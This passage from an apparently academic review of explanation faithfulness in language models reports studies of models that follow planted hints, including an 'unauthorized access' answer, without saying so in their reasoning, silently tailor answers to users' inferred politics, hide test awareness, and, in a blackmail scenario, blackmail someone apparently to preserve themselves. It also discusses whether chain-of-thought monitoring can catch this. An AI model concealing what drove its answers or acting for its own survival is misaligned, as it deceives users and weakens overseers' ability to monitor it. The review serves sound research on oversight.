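The trained interpreter is the small network the paper introduces. It does better on the implication measure than simply matching words between the facts and the target, but far worse on the probability measure. Llama's own explanations look mildly faithful by one measure and misleading by the other two. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the implication measure, partly because the probability measure favors methods that compute their scores from the same probabilities. That is a fair reason, but a claim about the faithfulness of self-explanations can then depend on how the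 researcher compares two texts.

The share of the prompt that each test keeps also varies here, much as it did in the uncorrected soft metrics. A method that selects more facts keeps more of the prompt in the sufficiency test and less in the comprehensiveness test, which should tend to widen its gap whichever facts it selects. The random baseline selected few facts by design, which may explain part of its negative gap.

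### Answers that survive the deletion

Removing the selected facts never brought comprehensiveness close to zero. For Llama, about 0.42 to 0.54 of the target remained, according to the implication measure, when methods with access only to text selected the facts, and 0.65 remained when the facts were selected at random. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the model's memory, since the model can write plausible text about a person without being given the facts.

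A large model may have relied on a piece of text even if deleting it has little effect, because the model may have learned the same information in training. For example, a model might copy Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry from a list of facts in its prompt, but still mention the prize after researchers delete it from the list. A small classifier trained on film reviews has much less stored knowledge to fall back on, so the same deletion could have a large effect on a small model and none on a large one, even if both had relied on the deleted words.

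But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The prompts told the models to use only the given facts, and Rezaee and colleagues did not separately test whether memory supplied the missing ones. Their scoring rule may also prevent low scores. It measures only whether the new biography implies or contradicts the target and discards the option "neither", so a biography that omits the prize need not score near 0. Comparing famous people with invented ones would help separate the two causes, because a model has no memories of an invented person. These tests also used only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although other parts of the study included GPT-4o mini.

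A model can also compensate for a deletion within a single pass. Researchers have often found that when they remove an internal component, such as an attention head, later layers partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Suppose that one component adds 3 points to the score for "positive", and that a later component adds 2 more points whenever the first is missing. Removing the first component then lowers the score by only 1 point. The deletion test therefore measures the loss that remains after the model compensates, which is smaller than the component's original contribution.

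One of Huang and Chan's experiments limits a kind of adaptation related to self-repair, although they didn't study self-repair itself. When words are removed, a model normally recomputes its attention and can attend to different words. In their fixed-routing test, they stored the attention weights from the intact text and reused them for the damaged text, so the model could not redirect its attention. Later layers could still compensate in other ways.

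The two procedures gave different results. Grad-ELLM, which had ranked first of nine on comprehensiveness for both models, fell to seventh for one of them with fixed attention weights. On BoolQ, one model had scored between 1.56 and 2.40 with normal attention, so removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. With fixed attention, no BoolQ score exceeded 0.71 for either model. Redirected attention probably explains part of the difference, though fixing the weights may also change the blank-input result by which every score is divided.

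Huang and Chan treat the two tests as answering different questions. Fixed routing measures what the deleted words contributed in the original run, which is what an explanation of the model's answer should report. Someone deciding whether to edit the prompt needs normal routing, which measures how the model responds without those words. Ordinary deletion scores mix the two effects, in proportions that may change as models grow.

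### Why raw scores differ between models

Even a perfect attribution can score higher on one model than on another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, proved this with simple examples. Their subject is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in output as inputs disappear one at a time:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1:i}) \right]$$

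where $x_{\setminus 1:i}$ is the input without its first $i$ parts in the chosen order. Starting with the most important part gives a version of comprehensiveness.

A deletion test can give different scores to two perfect explanations. For example, one model might add up four inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the true attributions. Removing inputs in order of importance lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The model that relies on fewer inputs therefore gets the better score.

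Redundant evidence has a larger effect. Edin and colleagues compared a model that needs either of two inputs with one that needs both. The best possible order of removal for the first model scored 0.60, which is worse than the 0.65 scored by the worst possible order for the second.

They found similar differences in real classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest score that any order of words could reach was about 0.3 for one version of RoBERTa and 0.8 for one version of BERT. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the former and poor for the latter. Their solution is to find the lower and upper limits for each model and text, and rescale:

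$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

If the lower limit were 0.05 in both cases, a raw score of 0.25 would become 0.80 for RoBERTa and 0.27 for BERT.

Edin and colleagues applied this rescaling to twelve models built on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. It mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods on a single model, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.99 between the raw and rescaled results. The ranking of models changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.25 for comprehensiveness on news articles. They counted eleven published studies that had compared raw scores across models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need checking. Some differences between models remained after rescaling, so the raw differences were not all artefacts.

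Nobody in these studies has applied the method to a model of several billion parameters, because it requires too much computation. Testing every deletion order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, since 12 words already have 479 million orders. A faster approximate search took about 10 minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. Running time grows in proportion to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 12 hours for one text of that length. Rescaling also has the other faults of the deletion test. It measures how close an explanation comes to the best score available on damaged inputs, and that score may reflect odd responses to strange text.

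The soft metrics divide by the effect of a blank input, but their scores still aren't comparable across models. Huang and Chan also tested Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to fit on one processor. Random attributions had an average sufficiency of 0.510 on that model, higher than any real method achieved on the two smaller models. Taken at face value, this would mean that random explanations of the 70-billion-parameter model are more faithful than the best explanations of an 8-billion-parameter one. On comprehensiveness, three established gradient-based methods scored below random attributions on the larger model.

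Changes in raw deletion scores with model size, such as the rise Heyen and colleagues found for DeBERTa, therefore can't show whether explanations become more or less faithful. Larger models may rely on more words, or on more redundant ones, and either would lower their scores even if the attributions were perfect. Comparing methods on one model is safer, as Crothers and colleagues concluded, provided each method keeps the same share of the text. These comparisons give some support to the view that findings from small classifiers carry over, since the methods still disagree and their rankings still change from model to model. Raw deletion scores don't support the view that larger models are easier to explain.

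### Training a model for the test

Another response is to change the model instead of the metric. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues argue that a deletion test is valid only if training has prepared the model for the inputs that the test creates. They also require agreement between an explanation and the model's behavior. If $\widehat{\Delta}$ is the change that the attribution predicts for an edit and $\Delta$ is the change that occurs, then for some tolerance $\xi$

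$$|\Delta - \widehat{\Delta}| \leq \xi$$

Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with missing words. Madsen and colleagues extend this idea to the pretraining of a language model, Steerling-8B. The model is trained to restore masked tokens, and the share of masked tokens varies throughout training, so it learns to treat a mask as a position with no information.

Steerling also passes most of its output through about 33,000 named concepts, plus unnamed ones that it learns, so each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly as a sum. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

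To test the effect of scale, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computation. Four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased, including how accurately the models detected concepts and how much of the output passed through them. In Steerling, 88 percent of the output's magnitude came through the concepts, slightly less than the 92 percent predicted from the smaller models. These results show that interpretability needn't decline with scale when engineers train for it.

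The improvement in the four measures doesn't show that attributions to input words become more faithful, because all four concern the concepts. It also can't be credited to making the deletion test valid, because the measures improved even in the half of the smaller models that were ordinary next-token predictors with no training on masks.

Steerling's method of scoring input words also fits the argument imperfectly. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in output when the mask replaces it, but they compute it with integrated gradients, moving gradually from the mask to the word. The model's training included both ends of that path but not the points between them, such as the one halfway between the mask and "superb". Masking one word at a time would match the definition better, but it would require an extra run for each word.

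Training a model to handle missing words can also lower its benchmark scores. During Steerling's training, the share of masked text rose towards 80 percent, and two benchmark scores began to fall once it passed about half. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues blame the masking schedule, which had worked well in small trials.

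This training doesn't remove the problem of recovered answers either, because a model trained entirely to restore masked words becomes good at guessing them from their surroundings. If "superb" is deleted from a glowing review, Steerling may infer that some word of praise stood there and give nearly the same output. The small drop would then validly measure what the rest of the review couldn't supply, but would understate how much the model had used the word when it was present.

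## Whether size or training decides what a reasoning model discloses

Deletion scores can't show whether explanations become more faithful as models grow. Researchers can instead compare models with hint tests, which check whether a model discloses that it followed a planted cue. A trend measured on small models might extend to frontier models if disclosure depends mainly on size, but it could break with any new model if disclosure depends mainly on training, which developers can change at any size.

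### The hint test

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. GPT-3.5 and other models of the time changed their answers and wrote reasoning that didn't mention the suggestion.

In later versions, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer moves to the hinted option, researchers count the hint as influential. A second language model, called the judge, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, writes the score as

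$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Suppose hints move 20 out of 100 answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 9 of those 20, a disclosure rate of 45 percent. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, since models don't always answer the same way twice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by assuming that chance changes fall evenly across the options. If two options without a hint each gained 2 answers, then about 2 of the 20 changes were probably due to chance, and the corrected rate is 9 out of 18, or 50 percent.

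The hint test follows the same logic as the planted shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues used on BERT. Researchers create a cause, confirm that it affects the output and check whether the explanation reports it. However, the planted tokens fully determined BERT's label, while a hint is usually one reason among several. The BERT experiment also tested attribution methods, whereas the hint test examines the model's own text, as Atanasova and colleagues' test with inserted words does. A text that mentioned everything in the prompt would pass both of these text-based tests. Many judges therefore look for a statement that the hint affected the answer, not just a mention of the hint.

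### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested how often two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, mentioned the hints they used. The hints included a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

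Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Disclosure tended to be lower on harder questions. In one example, Claude answered D without a hint and C after the researchers added metadata pointing to C, but its reasoning never mentioned the metadata.

These rates support the view that findings from small classifiers carry over, since the models wrote plausible reasoning that left out a known cause of their answers. But two models are too few to tell whether size or training is responsible for the omissions.

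### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models asked to reason step by step. The table shows, in percent, how often the models' reasoning described the influence of four kinds of cue. The last column gives the highest rate among the ordinary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

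| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the answer | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for the answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The most useful comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because both were trained from the same base model. R1 described the professor's influence 59 percent of the time and V3 only 7 percent, so size can't explain the difference. DeepSeek also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate R1's reasoning. That model described the professor's influence 48 percent of the time, while the ordinary Llama of the same size almost never did. The imitation was imperfect, since the model described the black square's influence only 9 percent of the time, and smaller models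 trained this way tended to disclose less. Size may therefore still matter when training is similar.

Reasoning models write chains of thought two to five times as long as those of ordinary models, which gives them more chances to mention a cue by accident. Chua and Evans therefore also counted how often a model described a cue as influential even though its answer had not changed. The reasoning models still did better on a score that penalizes such false reports. Asking ordinary models to include every relevant factor made no significant difference.

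Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary models learned to leave cues out. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which scores the whole response for how well people would like it, while R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. To test the idea, they collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one describing the cue and one not. When GPT-4o scored them for following instructions, the response that left out the cue scored higher 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on which model had written it. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both responses.

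This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that the developers have not released. It also doesn't explain why disclosure rates were close to zero for all the models, including the reasoning models, when the cue was a user asking, "Are you sure?" Chua and Evans suggest that a model's training may make some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

### Twelve open models

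Young ran the hint test on twelve open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of the six kinds of hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning behind them. Many of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both total and active parameters, in billions.

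| Model | Total | Active | Disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 37 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 5.1 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 32 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 11 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 37 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 10 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 3 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 9 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 7 | 56.9 |
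| QwQ-32B | 32 | 32 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 39.7 |

The logarithm of the active parameter count explained only 7 percent of the variation in disclosure ($R^2$ = 0.07). Young concludes that training and model family predict disclosure better than size does. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo, differ by almost 25 points in disclosure, and two DeepSeek models of nearly the same size differ by 15.

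But the relationship with size is weak only when size is measured in active parameters. Across the eleven models of known size, disclosure rises with total parameter count, with an $R^2$ of about 0.55. GPT-OSS-120B accounts for much of the difference, because it is one of the smallest models by active parameters but fairly large by total. Active parameters measure the computation per token, while the total is closer to how much a model can store, and nobody has shown which should matter for disclosure. Accuracy on the questions without hints also predicts disclosure, with an $R^2$ of about 0.47 across all twelve models.

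Young's study compared eleven models from eight developers, but it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training, because larger models also differ in data, training and release date. The study didn't vary the training of any one model, so "training" here covers everything that differs between developers. Models of the same size disclosed hints at very different rates, but size may still matter. Within the OLMo family, disclosure rose from 56.9 percent at 7 billion parameters to 81.0 percent at 32 billion.

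The kind of hint affected disclosure about as much as the choice of model did. The average disclosure rate was 35.5 percent for a statement that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion, 77.7 percent for a claim about the automatic grader, and 79.4 percent for an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 96.4 percent of the grader hints that changed its answers but only 24.2 percent of the professor's opinions. A model's overall disclosure rate therefore depends partly on which hints the researchers chose.

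Young also searched for keywords in both the reasoning and the final reply. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the gap would also appear if the replies only stated the answer. Either way, users who see only the reply will miss most of the disclosures.

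### The effect of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic used it to train an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The researchers expected disclosure to rise as the model came to rely more on its reasoning. The disclosure rate first rose by 63 percent of its starting value on MMLU and 41 percent on GPQA, then levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA.

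In a second experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings it said it had done so less than 2 percent of the time. The same kind of training can therefore raise disclosure or leave it close to zero, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

Another result seems to show that rewarding correct answers reduces faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a loss of 10 to 14 points, a figure from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which compared versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters at different stages of training. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good reasoning and answers. The table gives the percentage of cases that *RFEval* scored as faithful.

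| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 | Not tested |
| Both | 46.32 | 50.93 |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model lowered the score by less than a point, so the loss seems to depend on combining it with supervised fine-tuning.

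These scores measure how a model responds to a flawed argument, not whether it discloses hints. Han and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer it had not given. To count as faithful, the model had to let this argument change the direction of its reasoning or its answer, and it had to explain any switch of sides. If it continued the flawed argument and then gave its original answer, it counted as unfaithful. By their formula, a model also fails if it points out the flaw and returns to its original position, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. Training that makes a model better at catching mistakes could therefore lower its score.

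The two measures can rank the same model very differently. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest disclosure rate of Young's twelve models but the second-lowest score of the twelve that Han and colleagues tested. Han and colleagues' results don't show a consistent effect of size either. The score rose from 42 percent for Qwen3-8B to 73 percent for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 32 percent for GPT-OSS-20B to 27.5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

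Other measures improved during the training of the same Olmo 3 family. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the models' explanations became more helpful for predicting their behavior, and that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached its highest gain, 34.3 percent, at the end of reinforcement learning. Dalton (2026) gave reasoning about addition problems from one version of the 7-billion-parameter model to other versions in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Reasoning from the model after reinforcement learning led to more correct answers than reasoning from the model before it.

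Basu and Chakraborty found that o4-mini and models trained to imitate R1 gave the answers that depended most on individual written steps, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. However, they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved in their tests, so that part of their argument is circular.

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that this agreement generally fell when researchers trained models on questions about images. The paper also tested a reward that required both a correct answer and consistent reasoning. This does not establish that rewarding correct answers makes models hide hints, and Anthropic's experiment found a limited improvement in how often models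 disclosed them.

### Cues from tools

In all these tests, the cue was in the prompt. An agent may instead find it in an email or file it retrieves with a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested whether the cue's source affects disclosure, using fifteen open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives information suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative. The wording is the same whether this information appears in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It can be explicit, such as a summary of the user's views, or implicit, such as a browsing history.

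Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind such an answer stated an intention to tailor it (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all answers that followed the preference without stating this intention is

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

where UAR stands for unverbalized adoption rate. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the preference. If the reasoning states the intention in 60 percent of those cases, the UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it does so in only 20 percent, the UAR is 0.4, even though the model follows the preference just as often.

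All fifteen models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 (744 billion parameters) to 77 points for OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). The OLMo model had one of the highest disclosure rates in Young's study, where every hint was in the prompt. A model's high disclosure rate on questions typed by a user is therefore poor evidence of what it discloses as an agent.

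All the models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Asking them in the system prompt to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap between user and tool cues in seven models. For Qwen 3.5, however, the gap narrowed mainly because the model disclosed less about cues from users.

The researchers wrote the tool call and its result into the conversation rather than letting the models choose to call the tools, so the test covers only one step of an agent's work. The test is also stricter than most hint tests, because reasoning that mentions the user's views without stating an intention to follow them counts as a failure. A second judge produced higher rates for every model but confirmed the main differences.

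### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes a test that avoids planted hints, which critics could call artificial, by asking the same comparison in both directions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

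The researchers asked fifteen frontier models and one base model 4,834 such pairs, posing each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. For example, a model might answer one question correctly nine times out of ten and the reverse only three times, while leaning towards yes on similar questions. This pattern suggests that a preference for one answer influenced the result without appearing in the reasoning.

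The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84 percent without extended reasoning and 0.04 percent (two pairs) with it. Size can't explain this difference, because the model is the same in both modes. A much larger allowance for reasoning raised the rate slightly, because the model sometimes invented reasons for answers to questions it had previously declined to answer.

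These low rates don't contradict Claude's 25 percent disclosure rate. The hint test counts omissions only among answers that a hint changed, while this test counts contradictions among all pairs, most of which probably involve no strong bias. Hidden influences might rarely change a model's answers, and the model could still fail to mention them when they do.

Changing the order of a question might also change which facts the model recalls, which could produce contradictory answers without any hidden preference. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they found traces of the bias inside the model before it started reasoning. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76 percent of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria, so random variation had produced some of the original cases.

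### How the scorer changes the result

A measured disclosure rate depends on how disclosure is judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4 percent. The rate rose to 82.6 percent when a panel of three language models also judged the texts that the search had missed. It was 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

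The two methods disagreed most over the professor's opinion, where the combined method counted 97.3 percent of texts as disclosure and Claude counted 53.9 percent. Only the combined method counted 883 of the texts as disclosure, and only Claude counted 2. If the reasoning notes that a professor favors B and then argues for B from the facts of the question, a phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a stricter judge may decide that the opinion played no stated part in the argument. On this kind of hint, the two methods agreed barely more than they would by chance (Cohen's κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

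The choice also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgment, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Claude's standard is closer to the definition of faithfulness, which requires a model to report that a hint mattered, not just mention it. But Young had no human labels to check the judgments against. The relationship with total size doesn't depend much on this choice, since the combined method gives an $R^2$ of about 0.49 for the same eleven models.

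DeepSeek R1's disclosure rate was 39 percent in the 2025 study and 74.8 percent in Young's, and differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Young also used more explicit hints and may have tested an updated version of the model. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated the 2025 test on thirty models, using an automated system to run experiments that a person had designed. R1's disclosure rate was close to the published one when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, but much higher when the judge was Claude Opus 4.8.

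Redwood also found that all thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without a hint. This could be another reason R1's rate was higher in Young, which used only wrong hints, than in the 2025 study, which used both kinds.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

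Redwood quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. The card states that the model used the clues much less often than earlier models and in some settings "essentially not at all". A later card states that Anthropic does "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness", because the best tests relied on misbehavior that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. This is the vanishing signal problem that Mayne, Kang and colleagues described.

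Redwood's results contradict that explanation. Every Claude model it tested still followed hints, though newer ones did so less often than those in the 2025 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong suggestion, but it followed a black square marking a wrong answer on 24 percent of questions. A newer model can also disclose less than an older one from the same developer. GPT-5 disclosed wrong hints fairly often, but the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned them and followed them relatively often.

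The hint test is also harder to interpret for frontier models because many recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and all the GPT and Gemini models that Redwood tested, show users only a summary of their reasoning. The full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary omits. Disclosure rates for these models therefore aren't directly comparable with those for open models, which makes it harder to extend any trend in disclosure to frontier models.

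Models can also fail to mention influences other than planted hints. In the system card for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading, which were "not always verbalized". This is evidence that a recent frontier model doesn't disclose everything, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with those from hint tests.

### Whether reasoning must mention the hint

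METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, disputes the importance of these omissions. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning, and considers a complete account of every influence a very demanding standard.

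Copying a hinted answer takes no planning, so a model can do it without using the scratchpad. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its 2025 study were not hard enough to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it relied on. Low disclosure of hints is therefore weak evidence that a model would leave out the main steps of a long calculation.

METR's argument is less helpful to someone who needs to know about one particular influence, like the doctor checking a diagnosis, because easy-to-follow reasoning can still leave out the remark that decided the answer.

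## Whether the steps of a long reasoning text drive the answer

METR defends the chain of thought on the assumption that a model solving a hard task relies on the steps it writes down. If it does, a long reasoning text is a new kind of rationale, and a reader could explain an answer by finding the steps that produced it. The 2023 truncation tests measured whether chains of about four sentences mattered as a whole. Reasoning models can write hundreds of sentences, so researchers now try to measure the importance of each one.

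### Deleting, editing and resampling a step

Researchers can delete a step and keep the rest of the text, or edit a step and let the model continue from there. They can also discard a step with everything after it and let the model write on freely, which they call resampling. These methods can disagree when a model catches its own mistake. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 15, and a model works out how many are left:

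1. 4 trays of 12 make 46 rolls.
2. Selling 15 leaves 31.
3. Wait, let me check the multiplication.
4. 4 × 12 = 48, so 33 are left.

Suppose also that the model always answers 33 when it continues from the original text after step 3 or step 4. The table shows how far the share of runs ending in 33 might fall after each intervention.

| Step | Deletion | Editing | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (decides to check) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
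| 4 (recalculates) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Deleting step 3 changes nothing, because step 4 still contains the answer. If we delete step 4 and require an immediate answer, the model returns to 31 in 60 percent of runs. If we replace step 3 with "That looks right", the model stops at 31 in 70 percent of runs and finds the mistake in the rest. If we change step 4 to "4 × 12 = 44, so 29 are left", the model corrects the new error in 80 percent of runs. When we resample from step 3, the model decides to check in half of the runs. When it does check, it always gets 48 for 4 × 12, so resampling from step 4 has no effect.

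Deleting steps shows that the calculation affects the answer and the decision to check doesn't, while resampling steps shows the opposite. Both results are correct because deletion comes closer to measuring a step's direct effect on the answer, and resampling its total effect.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found a similar contrast in a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. They studied 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. At each sentence, they either forced the model to answer immediately or let it continue writing, 100 times in each case. Forced answers shifted most at sentences that carried out calculations. When the model continued writing, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer.

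Their resampling measure compares the final answers with and without a sentence $S_i$. The replacement $T_i$ might repeat the original in other words, so they count only runs in which its meaning differs:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, $A'$ is the answer after resampling, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they match.

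In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked toward an answer of 20, then converted the number to decimal and found the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the thirteenth sentence, which began the conversion, greatly improved the model's chances of answering correctly. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this effect, presumably because the model had not yet done the calculation.

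### Steps that come back and steps that seem foreign

Replacing a sentence doesn't always remove its content, because the model may express it again later. If the sentence where a model checks its multiplication is replaced, the model might still do the check two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until nothing similar to the original sentence appeared in the rest of the text. They tested this on a scenario in which reasoning models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. A reader would probably take statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" as the motive, but these disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the models' decisions. Sentences that formed the plan had larger effects.

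The same study found that edits can understate a step's influence. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. When the researchers instead used sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated at that point, blackmail fell much more, in some cases to zero. A handwritten sentence may be text the model would never have produced, much as a review with missing words is unlike the text BERT was trained on.

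Deletion has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the rest of the text in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes null results from interventions on single steps to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the widest test of deletion on frontier models, but redundancy in the reasoning makes their results harder to interpret. On school mathematics problems, removing one sentence of the reasoning changed o4-mini's answer 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.4 percent for Kimi-K2.5. Yet Kimi solved 96 percent of the problems with written reasoning but only 2 percent when told to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi needs the structure of the reasoning but not its content. A simpler explanation is that later sentences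 repeat earlier results, as step 4 does in the baker's problem. Kimi also reached the same answer 91 percent of the time when given only one of its sentences, so it may have solved the problem again during the test.

### Judged and actual importance

Reading is much cheaper than resampling, so developers often ask a language model to judge which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether such judgments match the steps' actual effects. They borrowed a measure from reinforcement learning, the advantage of a step $a$ after the text $s$:

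$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

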